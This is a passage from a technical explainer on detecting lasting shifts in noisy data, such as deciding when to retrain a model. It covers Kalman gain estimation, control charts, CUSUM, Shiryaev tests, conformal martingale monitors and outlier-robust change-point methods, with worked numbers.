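The correlation is −0.5 if the scores contain only noise, −0.33 if q is 1, and 0 if they contain only steps. An operator can also use past scores to estimate the noise variance, which is the negative of the covariance, and the step variance, which is the variance plus twice the covariance.

These estimates need a lot of data when the steps are small. With 100 differences, the measured correlation typically misses the true one by 0.07 or 0.08. That is accurate enough to tell q = 1 from pure noise, but not q = 0.01, for which the true correlation is −0.498. Comparing scores that are further apart makes small steps easier to detect. Between scores 100 days apart, noise still contributes 2 to the variance of the difference, while steps of 0.1 a day contribute 1. But it takes years to collect many separate 100-day gaps.

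Short shocks can also distort the calculated gain. Suppose q is 0.01 and a record of 100 differences includes one two-day shock of 4. The shock adds 4 to one difference, nothing to the next and −4 to the one after. Because the rise and fall aren't in neighbouring differences, they look like two large steps. On average, the estimated step variance rises from 0.01 to 0.33, and the gain calculated from it rises from 0.095 to 0.43. If the shock lasted only one day, the fall would immediately follow the rise, as with noise, and the calculated gain would drop slightly, from 0.095 to 0.089. An operator should look for short shocks in the record before using it to set K.

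### Estimating noise and movement together

Some methods estimate how fast the level moves but take the noise variance as a fixed input. Piray and Daw's 2020 filter, for example, raises its estimate of the step variance after an unexpectedly large movement, which raises the learning rate.

Holding the wrong quantity constant can move the gain in the wrong direction. Suppose that during a holiday the operator computes the daily score from a quarter as many users, which doubles the standard deviation of the noise. If the level still moves by 0.1 a day, the gain should fall from 0.095 to 0.05. An operator who assumed that the noise had not changed would attribute all the extra variance in the day-to-day differences to steps in the level and raise the gain to 0.87.

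Wrongly assuming that the steps have not changed causes the opposite error. If the steps grew from 0.1 to 1 a day, the gain should rise to 0.62, but an operator who assumed they were still 0.1 would attribute the extra variance to noise and lower the gain to 0.08. In the holiday case, the operator could avoid the mistake by calculating the expected noise from the number of users included in each score.

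Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, describe a learner that estimates both the step variance, which they call volatility, and the noise variance, which they call stochasticity, from the outcomes it observes. Both variances can change over time. Exact calculation is not feasible, so the learner keeps many pairs of guesses about the two variances, runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and gives more weight to the pairs that predict the outcomes well. Shephard used a similar method on US inflation, running 1,000 or more filters in parallel.

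Piray and Daw tested their learner on simulated series with a step variance of 0.5 or 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 or 3. The formula for K gives the best steady gain in each case:

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Step variance 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Step variance 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Across 10,000 simulations, the learner raised its learning rate when the steps were larger and lowered it when there was more noise, although it had to infer both variances. When the researchers removed its ability to estimate noise, its learning rate rose with noise. When they instead removed its ability to estimate the step variance, its learning rate fell as the steps grew. The same reversals occur in the holiday example.

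The full model also accounts for two apparently conflicting results from animal experiments. Animals rewarded after only some of the signals take longer to stop responding once the rewards end than animals rewarded after every signal. In the model, inconsistent rewards raise the estimate of noise, so each missing reward has less effect. In another experiment, rats learned to expect an electric pulse after a tone. A few trials without the pulse then made them learn faster when the pulse became stronger. This surprise came abruptly after a stable period, so the model's estimate of volatility rises instead.

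### How well people tell them apart

An operator who judges a trend by eye has to make the same distinction. Piray and Daw ran two large experiments to test whether people can do this (*Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, 2024). Participants raised their learning rates when the hidden quantity moved more and lowered them when the observations were noisier, as the theory recommends.

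In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) repeated one of these tasks with 2,532 people. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins that a hidden bird dropped. The bird's flight supplied the steps and the wind supplied the noise, and four blocks combined low and high levels of each. Participants knew that the bird and the wind acted separately, but had to work out how strong each was from where the bags landed. The researchers measured each learning rate by how far people moved the bucket in response to the last miss.

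The average participant again adjusted in the right direction for both noise and movement, but individuals varied widely. Fang and Piray based their cut-offs on the average effects in an earlier sample of 643 people. By those cut-offs, 526 participants adjusted clearly and correctly to both, 349 treated noise as movement, and 315 treated movement as noise. The other 1,342 fitted none of these groups. The cut-offs were meant to identify fairly extreme cases, so the counts are a poor guide to how common milder versions of each mistake are.

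People did worse in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, a study by Pulcu and Browning. Seventy participants played six blocks of 60 trials, the first for practice. On each trial they chose between two shapes, each of which carried both a win and a loss of money. In stable blocks the average outcome for a shape stayed the same, while in volatile blocks it jumped between 25–40 pence and 60–75 pence every 9 to 15 trials. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 35 pence. Strong noise and large jumps produced a similar range of outcomes, so participants had to use the order of the outcomes to distinguish noise from jumps.

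Participants learned faster when the average jumped, but extra noise did not reduce their learning rates overall (p = 0.43). In the stable blocks, noise raised their learning rates when it should have lowered them (p = 0.031). In the volatile blocks, it lowered them slightly, though this could be chance (p = 0.11). If the jumps are treated as random steps, then by the formula for K the gain in the volatile blocks should fall roughly from about 0.83 to 0.25. Pulcu and Browning's statistical model for the task did lower its learning rate when noise increased.

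Pulcu and Browning then made this model's estimates of noise and volatility coarser until its choices resembled each participant's. The best match required coarser estimates of noise than of volatility, and the coarser model often classified noisy trials as volatile. This suggests that people were trying to adjust for noise but mistook much of it for real change. It is not strong evidence by itself, because the model was fitted to the same choices it was meant to explain. Pupil measurements from 36 participants give some separate support, since the coarser model explained variation in pupil size that the original did not, though this result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04).

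Participants in the bird task may have done better because they knew there were two separate influences. Pulcu and Browning did not tell their participants about the different kinds of uncertainty. They also point to earlier experiments in which people did lower their learning rates for noisier outcomes. In one, the screen showed the noise level, and in others the real changes averaged 100 units while the noise was 5 or 10. Showing the normal spread of the daily score beside each new value might similarly help an operator.

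## Control charts and change-point tests

Control charts and change-point tests give the operator a rule for deciding when the evidence of a change is strong enough to justify an update that happens all at once, such as retraining a model. Each day the operator computes a number from the scores so far and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

The average run length is the mean time a test runs before it raises an alarm. It should be long when conditions haven't changed, because every alarm is then false, and short after a change, when it measures the detection delay. Raising the threshold lengthens the average run length in both cases.

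### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart's control chart, designed for factory measurements, compares the latest score with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the normal mean. In the running example, the operator raises an alarm on any day when the score for shorter answers is above 3. The probability of such a score in normal conditions is 0.00135, so false alarms come 1/0.00135 = 741 days apart on average. After a lasting shift to a mean of 1, the limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so the daily probability of an alarm is 0.0228 and the average delay is 44 days.

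The delay is long because the chart uses only one score at a time. Ten scores of 1.5 in a row would not trigger an alarm, although in normal conditions ten scores average that high only about once in a million times. Xie and colleagues call this "information loss". They also report Pollak and Krieger's result that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other test has a better chance than this chart of detecting a change on the day it happens. In the running example, that chance is 2% for the shift to 1 and 84% for a jump of 4.

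### The exponentially weighted chart

An operator can use earlier scores by charting the exponentially weighted estimate instead of the latest score. With a learning rate K of 0.095, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.22 when conditions are unchanged, so a limit of three standard deviations is 0.67. With K = 1, the estimate equals the latest score and the chart is the same as the Shewhart chart.

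After the shift to 1, the average estimate passes the limit of 0.67 on the twelfth day, though noise can make the alarm come earlier or later. Low scores from before the shift can also delay the alarm. If the estimate were −0.4 when the shift began, its average would not pass the limit until the fifteenth day.

### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this delay by discarding old evidence against a change. It measures evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a score is under the changed conditions than under normal ones. If y is the day's score, the ratio for a mean of 1 against a mean of 0 is

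exp(−(y − 1)²/2) / exp(−y²/2) = exp(y − 1/2).

The likelihood ratios of independent scores multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithm here is y − 1/2, and the test adds it to a running sum that never falls below zero:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + y(t) − 1/2).

The sum starts at zero, and the operator raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. If the first five scores are 0.3, 1.4, −0.6, 1.1 and 2.0, the sum after each score is 0, 0.9, 0, 0.6 and 2.1. The third score would have taken the sum to −0.2, so it went back to zero.

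The reset at zero lets the operator test for a change without knowing in advance which day it will begin. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that W(t) equals the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over all possible starting days, so the operator is always testing the recent stretch of days that looks most like a change.

The 1/2 in the formula is half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the general rule of subtracting δ/2 from each score to detect a shift of size δ. Subtracting less makes the chart better at detecting small shifts but slower to react to large ones.

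### Run lengths for the daily score

David Siegmund's approximation gives the average run lengths without simulation. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, state it in a form that fits the running example. With b = h + 1.166, the average run length is

2(e^b − b − 1) in unchanged conditions, and

2(e^(−b) + b − 1) after the shift to 1.

The 1.166 corrects for overshoot, since the sum moves in jumps and rarely lands exactly on the threshold or zero. At threshold 5, b is 6.166, and the formulas give one false alarm in 938 days and a delay of 10.3 days. At threshold 3, they give one false alarm in 119 days and a delay of 6.4 days.

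These figures are very close to the more exact ones in the SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a software manual with numerically computed tables:

| Chart | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect the shift to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit 3 | 741 | 44.0 |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| CUSUM, threshold 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

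The delays include the day of the alarm and apply when the sum is zero at the start of the shift. In normal conditions the sum averages about 0.5, so a typical delay is about a day shorter.

Raising the threshold by one unit adds about two days of delay because scores average 1 after the shift, so the sum grows by an average of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 each day. It also multiplies the time between false alarms by 2.85, 2.78 and 2.74 in successive rows of the table. These factors approach e, about 2.72.

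The factor of e comes from the likelihood ratio. When conditions haven't changed, the daily ratio averages 1, and so does the product of the ratios over any fixed stretch of days. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most an e^(−h) probability of reaching e^h. Raising the threshold h by 1 therefore makes a false alarm from any given starting day about e times less likely.

At a threshold of about 4.8, the CUSUM has the same 741 days between false alarms as the Shewhart chart, but it detects the shift to 1 in about 10 days instead of 44. In a comparison by the software maker JMP, a CUSUM with threshold 5 took 38 days on average to detect a shift of 0.5, compared with 155 for a Shewhart chart. The advantage disappears for large changes. For a shift of 4, the CUSUM took 2.0 days and the Shewhart chart 1.2. JMP's charts also raise alarms when scores fall, so they give false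 alarms about twice as often as the charts in the table above.

### Choosing a threshold

An operator can use the losses from the break-even example to choose a threshold. Suppose lasting shifts come about once every 500 days and the operator makes an update after every alarm. Each false alarm then adds a loss of 20 units, for making and undoing the update, and each day of delay adds 1. Over 500 days, the total loss from false alarms and delay is about 91 units at threshold 3, 21 at threshold 5 and 16 at threshold 6. It is lowest at a threshold between 6 and 7, and rises slowly at higher thresholds.

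This calculation leaves out shocks, and two days of scores around 4 would add about 7 to the sum. It also assumes that the operator knows the normal mean and standard deviation. According to the SAS tables, at threshold 5, false alarms come every 142 days instead of every 931 if the normal mean is 0.25 rather than 0. They come every 27 days if a holiday doubles the standard deviation of the noise. An operator who sees several alarms in one quarter should check the baseline before looking for a cause.

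An average of 931 days to a false alarm also doesn't guarantee a first year without one. The standard deviation of that time is about as large as its average, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is about 32%. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) point out that a CUSUM with a constant threshold will eventually raise a false alarm. They propose a threshold that rises with the logarithm of time, which keeps the probability of ever raising one below a chosen level.

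This protection slows detection. To keep that probability below 1% in the running example, one version of their threshold rises from 12.0 on day 100 to 14.6 on day 1,000. Detecting the shift would take about 25 days at the first threshold and 30 at the second.

### The shortest possible delay

In 1971, Gary Lorden defined a standard for comparing tests. Among tests whose average run length in unchanged conditions is at least some chosen value γ, the best is the one with the shortest worst-case detection delay. The worst-case delay is the average delay when the change comes on the worst possible day and follows the worst possible scores.

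Whatever the earlier scores were, the CUSUM can't be below zero when the change comes, so the average delay is longest when the sum is zero at the change. The delays in the table are therefore also the worst-case delays, apart from the convention of counting the day of the alarm.

Lorden proved that as γ grows, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

log(γ) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per score after the change. It measures how quickly evidence builds up. For a shift of size δ in a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, D is δ²/2. In the running example D is 1/2, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 days of delay. Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as long.

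The formula is accurate only as a limit. For a run length γ of 938 days, it gives a delay of 13.7 days, but the CUSUM takes only 10.3. The formula omits a constant that, in this example, shortens the delay by about 3.4 days however large γ is. That is a quarter of the formula's figure at γ = 938 and an eighth at a million. The formula shows how delay grows with γ, but an operator setting a threshold should use Siegmund's approximation or a table.

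In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. For any γ, no test with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. Both proofs assume that the scores are independent, that the operator knows their distribution before and after the change, and that there is a single, permanent change. Lorden's limit also requires D to be positive and finite. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe later work by Tze Leung Lai that extends Lorden's limit, but not Moustakides's exact result, to dependent data.

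CUSUM makes a strong assumption about the distribution after the change. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 is the best test for that shift, but if the mean rises only to 0.5, the sum has no upward trend. It then reaches the threshold only through noise, after an average of 38 days if the threshold is 5.

### Shiryaev's Bayesian version

Albert Shiryaev's test starts from a probability for the date of the change. On each day before the change, there is a fixed probability ρ, called the hazard rate, that it happens on the next. The operator keeps a running probability p that the change has already happened. Each day this first rises to q = p + (1 − p)ρ, to allow for a change since yesterday. Bayes' rule then combines it with the likelihood ratio L of the new score:

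new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

Suppose ρ is 0.01 and p starts at 0. A score of 2 has a likelihood ratio of e^1.5, or about 4.5, and raises p to 4%. A second score of 2 raises it to 20%. The operator raises an alarm when p reaches a threshold.

Shiryaev proved that this test has the shortest average delay for a given probability of raising an alarm before the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated it for a shift from 0 to 1 with ρ = 0.01, which matches the running example. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% reduced the probability of a false alarm from 5.9% to 0.6% but increased the average delay from 8.9 to 13.9 days.

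Lorden's criterion suits operators who can't estimate how often changes happen, but it evaluates tests by their worst-case performance. Shiryaev's test does better on average if the assumed hazard rate is about right. The p in Shiryaev's test is different from the p in the break-even rule, which is the probability that the change will last.

The Shiryaev–Roberts test is the limit of Shiryaev's test as ρ approaches zero. It resembles the CUSUM, but sums the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days instead of taking the largest.

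### Betting that something has changed

All these tests use likelihood ratios, which an operator can compute only by assuming a distribution for the data before and after a change. Nobody knows either distribution for data such as the text of user requests. A conformal test martingale replaces the likelihood ratio with a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

The operator gives each new observation a number for how unusual it is, such as the error in a model's prediction. The operator then finds p, the proportion of all observations so far with a lower number, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, every ordering of the observations is equally likely. In that case, whatever the distribution of the data, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and does not depend on earlier values of p.

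The bettor starts with 1 unit of capital and stakes all of it each time. One possible bet multiplies the capital by

1 + (p − 0.5),

which pays off when observations are unusually high. If p is 0.9, the capital rises by 40%, and if p is 0.2 it falls by 30%. When nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bettor has no way to make an expected profit. A large gain is therefore evidence of a change.

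If nothing changes, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long monitoring continues.

The test is slower when the distributions are unknown. Suppose the operator has a long record of normal daily scores when the mean rises to 1, and makes the bet above every day. The capital at first grows by about 23% on a typical day and takes about 22 days to go from 1 to 100. If the distributions are known, the operator can instead bet using the likelihood ratio, which averages 1 in normal conditions. The capital then grows by about 65% on a typical day and takes about nine days to reach 100.

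### When to retrain

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, used this method to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. They trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then switched to red wines without giving the monitor any signal of the change. In one setup, they split the training data into three parts and ran a separate series of bets on each. If the data never change, a rule of retraining when any of the three reaches 100 times its starting capital has at most a 3% chance of ever triggering. With a random forest as the model, all three reached around 10^70.

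The delay depended heavily on how the monitor measured error. In 1,000 simulations with a neural network model, the median alarm came after 55 red wines when the monitor used the signed error and 88 when it used only the size of the error. With a random forest, the figures were 70 and 222. A monitor that did not use the ratings, and measured only how far each wine's chemistry was from the training examples, took 29. However, that monitor would also raise an alarm when the inputs had changed but the model still predicted well, so retraining would be unnecessary.

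In some runs the capital stopped growing after several hundred red wines. The monitor ranks each observation among all those so far, so red wines gradually become part of what counts as normal. If the capital has not reached the threshold by then, it may never do so.

A long period without a shift causes a different problem, because a bet that averages 1 still loses capital on a typical day. With the bet above, 1 unit shrinks to about 0.01 over 100 unchanged days. After the shift, the operator would need about 22 days to get back to 1 and another 22 to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues therefore also tested conformal versions of the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts tests, which measure gains since each possible starting day. These tests control the average run length rather than the probability of ever raising a false alarm. On the wine data, where the change came after 1,000 calibration wines, they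 detected it only slightly faster or no faster, but with much higher thresholds.

### Reaching the limit without known distributions

Vovk and colleagues proved limits on false alarms but studied detection speed only through experiments. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the older methods can be very slow. In one example, the delay is almost always at least about 9% of the time before the change, so a change after 1,000 days would take about 90 days or more to detect. The conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts tests can also be slow with a poorly chosen bet. Their delay can grow with the square root of the required run length, while the best possible delay grows only with its logarithm.

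Their solution starts a new series of bets every day, each with fresh capital, so that losses before the change don't count against later gains. Each series spreads its capital over a growing list of betting functions, since nobody knows in advance which will make gains. The method also uses recent values of p to identify which ones have become more common, and reorders the next values so that the more common ones count as high.

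With this design, the delay approaches log(γ)/D or less, where γ is the required average run length. That matches Lorden's limit, even though the operator knows neither distribution. In simulations where the mean rose from 0 to 1.2, a simpler version with a fixed scoring rule was up to about 350 times faster than the older betting method, and the gains were largest when the change came latest. The new method also limits early false alarms. When γ is 10,000, the chance of one in the first 100 observations is at most 1%.

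The result applies when the change comes late enough for the monitor to have learned what normal data look like. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this condition is unavoidable for monitors that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose an assistant has desktop users for its first 20 days and phone users from then on. Apart from those 20 days, the data look the same as if it had always had phone users. More data from phone users add no information about the first 20 days, so no such monitor is guaranteed to detect every possible change.

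### Harmful and harmless changes

The guarantees for these charts, tests and bets don't cover how long a change will last, so an alarm during a two-day shock doesn't violate them. The same is true of newer monitors that try to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, although these can prevent some unnecessary updates.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in a model's inputs and raises an alarm for changes it cannot adapt to. One example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from patients' records. If more young adults arrive, the inputs change, but the model still predicts their risk well because it has seen many patients like them. If a new microbe is unusually dangerous to children, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, and the model needs an update.

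WATCH runs two series of bets. The first uses only the inputs. When its capital grows large enough, WATCH starts to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and the main series then gives more weight to past cases that resemble current ones. If the mix of inputs has changed but the outcomes for each kind of input have not, the weighted p-values should still be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the main series' capital should not grow.

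Which series grows also suggests a cause. When only the input series grows, the system can probably adapt to the change. When only the main series grows, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. When both grow, the inputs have probably moved too far from the training data for reweighting to work.

In a test on medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of patients without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The ordinary conformal monitor raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH narrowed its intervals and raised none. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes but did for the most severe one.

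WATCH's weighting reduces unnecessary alarms, but WATCH was no faster than the ordinary conformal monitor at detecting harmful changes. On the medical data, their average delays were 116 and 115 observations, respectively. A method that tracks how often the prediction intervals miss the true value took 537 with the same 1% limit on false alarms.

The original proof of WATCH's false-alarm guarantee lacked a condition, which Prinster and colleagues added after finding a counterexample with three observations. The condition is that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. It holds for the kind of input change in their experiments, so their results remain valid. But a user's next request often depends on the order of earlier ones, so an operator can't assume the condition holds for conversations.

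Whether a shift is harmless also depends on the policy. Suppose phone users have always wanted shorter answers, and a new app doubles their share of the traffic. A model that takes the device into account already gives each group the right length, so it needs no update. But if the system prompt sets one length for everyone, the best length has changed, and a monitor that adjusts for the mix of devices could miss the change.

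### Detecting harm without labels

WATCH requires the true outcome for each prediction, but outcomes often arrive late, and most users never rate an answer. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's errors from the inputs alone. On labelled data, they choose a cut-off for the estimated error that flags as many actual large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a set share, such as 20%. After release, they track the proportion of cases above the cut-off. They raise an alarm when this proportion, adjusted for false flags and sampling error, exceeds the original rate of large errors plus a tolerance.

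The second model can be inaccurate as long as it separates large errors from small ones. In tests on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but caught 40% to 90% of the large ones. After the data changed, the share of false flags mostly stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags make up no larger a proportion of all cases after release than before, which the operator cannot check without labels. A new group of users whose requests look difficult but are easy for the model would violate this assumption. The method also cannot detect a change that makes the model worse without changing the inputs. For example, if users start wanting shorter answers to the same questions, the second model's estimates stay the same.

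The method tests the average rate of large errors since release, so a new problem moves the average less the longer the system has been running. Suppose 10% of cases are above the cut-off for the first 1,000 days, and the share then permanently doubles. After another 100 days, the running average is still only 10.9%. A two-day fault that pushes every case above the cut-off would raise a 10% average to 36% if it happened in the first week, but to only 10.2% after 1,000 days. The same short fault could therefore trigger an alarm in a new system and go unnoticed in an old one.

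## Keeping short spikes from triggering an update

An ordinary CUSUM wrongly raises an alarm for the two-day shock in the running example, because the two scores of 4 raise the sum from 0 to 7, past the threshold of 5. With noise, about 96% of such shocks trigger an alarm. Using the figures from the break-even example, an operator who updated after every alarm would lose nearly 20 units each time.

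Raising the threshold is a poor remedy. At a threshold of 10, most shocks of this size would pass without an alarm, but the lasting shift to 1 would take about 20 days to detect. Two days at 6 would still raise the sum to 11 and trigger an alarm.

The CUSUM has this weakness because the highest value it has reached measures the most evidence in any stretch of days, whether or not that stretch continues to the present. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) shows that this highest value is also the likelihood-ratio statistic for a change that begins and later reverses.

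### Capping each day's contribution

A simple repair is to limit how much one day can add. With a cap of 1, the sum becomes

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + min(y(t) − 1/2, 1)).

Two days at 4 now raise the sum from 0 to 2, and so would two days at 40.

Let c be the cap and h the threshold. No day can add more than c, so m days can add at most mc. If the sum is zero when a shock begins, a shock of m days therefore cannot cause an alarm while it lasts, however large it is, as long as

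mc < h.

With a daily cap of 1 and a threshold of 5, a shock of up to four days cannot trigger an update if the sum starts at zero. More generally, if the sum starts at s, a shock of m days cannot trigger an update if s + mc < h, where c is the daily cap and h is the threshold.

The cap also discards some evidence of real shifts, because every score above 1.5 counts as 1.5. After a lasting shift moves the average score to 1, the sum grows by an average of about 0.30 a day instead of 0.5. At a threshold of 5, detection takes about 16 days instead of 10.

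But the cap also makes false alarms rarer, because many of them start with one or two very high scores. The operator can therefore lower the threshold and recover most of the lost time. The figures for the capped charts are approximate, and the last column includes alarms in the days just after the shock.

| Chart | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect the shift to 1 | Chance that the two-day shock leads to an alarm |
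|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, threshold 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 96% |
| Cap 1, threshold 5 | 6,200 | 15.7 | 3% |
| Cap 1, threshold 3.7 | 950 | 11.4 | 15% |

With the threshold at 3.7, the operator detects the shift about one day later than with the ordinary CUSUM, at nearly the same rate of false alarms. Some shocks still lead to an alarm, either because the sum was already well above zero when the shock began or because the shock leaves the sum high enough for ordinary noise to push it past the threshold.

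Capping also delays the detection of a large lasting shift. If the mean rises to 4 and stays there, the ordinary CUSUM usually raises an alarm on the second day, while the capped one with a threshold of 3.7 usually takes four days. Any rule that raises no alarm for a two-day shock of the same size will have some delay like this.

If the cap is too small, the sum has no upward trend even after a lasting shift. With a cap of 0.3, for example, the average daily contribution after the shift to 1 is slightly negative.

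Capping is one case of a more general method. *Robust change point tests by bounded transformations* (2019) passes every observation through a function with a limited range and then computes a CUSUM from the results. It recommends first standardising the data with the median and the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), because a few extreme values barely affect either one. In a record full of old shocks, the ordinary standard deviation would be too large, which would make real shifts look small.

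### Why the loss has to be bounded

Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, use a similar cap in a method that divides a whole record into segments, each with its own level. The method measures how badly each observation fits its segment's level, sums these losses, and adds a penalty β for every segment. It then picks the division with the lowest total.

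The usual loss is the squared distance from the level, which makes the method very sensitive to outliers. The Huber loss grows only linearly once the distance passes some value K. The biweight loss equals the squared distance up to K and stays at K² beyond that.

Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that making the loss grow more slowly isn't enough if it still has no upper limit. Suppose one observation moves further and further from the rest. If it has its own segment, the segment fits it perfectly, so the total the method minimizes doesn't depend on how extreme the observation is. If it shares a segment with another observation, the segment's level must miss one of them by at least half the distance between them, so the loss grows without limit as the outlier moves away. Beyond some point, the method will always give the outlier its own segment and report two changes because of a single bad reading.

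With a bounded loss, the method can't give a short run of outliers its own segment. Let B be the largest possible loss for one observation. Merging a segment of m observations into its neighbour removes one penalty β and adds at most mB to the total loss, so the best division contains only segments longer than β/B. The capped CUSUM rule uses the same arithmetic, with the threshold in place of the penalty. For the biweight loss, B is K², so with K = 2 and noise of standard deviation 1, a penalty of 8 or more rules out segments of one or two days.

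The biweight method also checks whether the new observations agree with each other, which the capped CUSUM does not. Scores of 4, 9, 2 and 14 add as much to the capped sum as four scores of 4, but under the biweight loss the four equal scores are much stronger evidence of a new level.

### What the experiments found

Fearnhead and Rigaill's main example comes from a probe that measures rock as it descends a borehole. The readings jump when the probe enters a new layer, and the drillers want to know quickly so they can adjust the drill. The probe also malfunctions briefly at times and gives very low readings. Most earlier analyses used data with these readings removed. On the full data, the squared-error method could not distinguish malfunctions from new layers, while the biweight method found all the obvious layers and reported no change at the malfunctions.

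The settings ruled out segments shorter than 18 observations. When the data arrived one reading at a time, the method needed 21 to 27 observations to report most changes and 40 to report the least pronounced one.

Another test, closer to the operator's problem, used a wireless security device whose signal changes permanently if somebody tampers with it and temporarily if people walk past. In a controlled experiment, people moved around the device before somebody tampered with it after 22 minutes. Fearnhead and Rigaill set the minimum segment length to 20 seconds, and the method reported only the tampering in all six series they show. They chose those six from the device's 90 series to cover different patterns, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish an error rate.

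In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, the biweight loss usually gave the most accurate estimate of the underlying level, and it lost little accuracy when the noise was close to normal. The exception was a series that alternated between two levels in segments only slightly longer than the minimum length, where the method could treat every second segment as a run of outliers and miss the changes. An operator could miss real shifts in the same way if they last only a little longer than the shocks.

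*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) presents R-FOCuS, a fast detector for live data that uses the biweight loss to protect against single outliers. On records of processor use from Amazon servers, R-FOCuS found 82% of the anomalies that experts had marked, but 42% of its alarms were still false. Numenta HTM, previously the best method on these data, found 76% of the anomalies, and 50% of its alarms were false.

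### How much contamination a detector can tolerate

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits on how well any detector can perform when some of the data are bad. In its model, each observation has a probability of up to ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution, even the most misleading one possible.

Bad data set a lower limit on the size of shift that can be detected reliably. If a fraction ε of the data is bad and the good data have tails like those of a normal distribution, this limit is proportional to ε√log(1/ε), because the bad data alone could move the average by about that much. With one bad day in 20, the limit is 0.09 standard deviations times an unknown constant. Collecting more data doesn't make smaller shifts reliably detectable. Shifts between the limit and about one standard deviation take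 roughly as long to detect as in clean data.

For very large jumps, contamination puts a lower limit on the delay instead. A run of k bad days has a probability of at most ε^k, which for ε = 1/20 and four days is 1 in 160,000. The detector has to wait until the run is too long to be a plausible accident. This takes about

log(Δ/α) / log(1/ε)

days, again up to a constant, where Δ is the number of days before the change and α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. With Δ = 1,000, α = 1% and ε = 1/20, the formula gives 3.8 days.

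The calculation assumes that bad days occur independently. Real shocks often last several days, so four bad days in a row are far more common than the calculation predicts, and an operator has to wait longer than it suggests.

### Ignoring a known nuisance change

If the operator knows what harmless changes look like, the detector can compare them directly with harmful ones. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, use the example of a motor whose vibrations change when a bearing fails (the critical change) and also when its load changes (the nuisance change).

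The method requires knowing how the data are distributed under normal conditions, after the nuisance change alone, after the critical change alone, and after both. For each day in a recent window, it calculates how well the data fit a critical change starting that day. It divides this by the best fit without a critical change, allowing for a nuisance change on any date. The operator raises an alarm when the logarithm of the largest ratio reaches a threshold b.

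Lau and Tay prove that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b/2, no matter when the nuisance change happens. They also prove that, as b grows, no test with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay, as long as the critical change alone doesn't look too much like the nuisance change alone. They extend the limit on false alarms, but not the optimality result, to critical changes of unknown size.

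In the running example, the four means could be 0 in normal conditions, 4 during a shock, 1 after a shift, and 5 when a shock and a shift coincide. During the shock the statistic stays at zero, because a mean of 4 fits the scores best. After the shock ends, the statistic can rise without a shift, because Lau and Tay's model treats the nuisance change, here the shock, as permanent. If the scores are 4, 4, 0 and 0, a lasting rise to 4 fits the last two badly and normal conditions fit the first two badly, so a shift to 1 fits the four scores better than either. The statistic rises to 3 on the first day after the shock and to 6 on the second, which is past a threshold of 5. To prevent this false alarm, the operator would have to add a return to normal to the list of harmless explanations.

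The method also identifies the nuisance change by its size. It would therefore treat a lasting shift to a mean of 4 as a shock, however long it continued, and would never alert the operator.

Lau and Tay tested the method on recordings of real motor bearings, joined together to create changes at known points. In these recordings, which had 12,000 samples a second, it detected failures only 1 to 4 samples sooner than a simpler two-stage CUSUM. They suggest using a simpler method when computing power is limited and the distributions are far apart.

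### Testing for an accident of the old distribution

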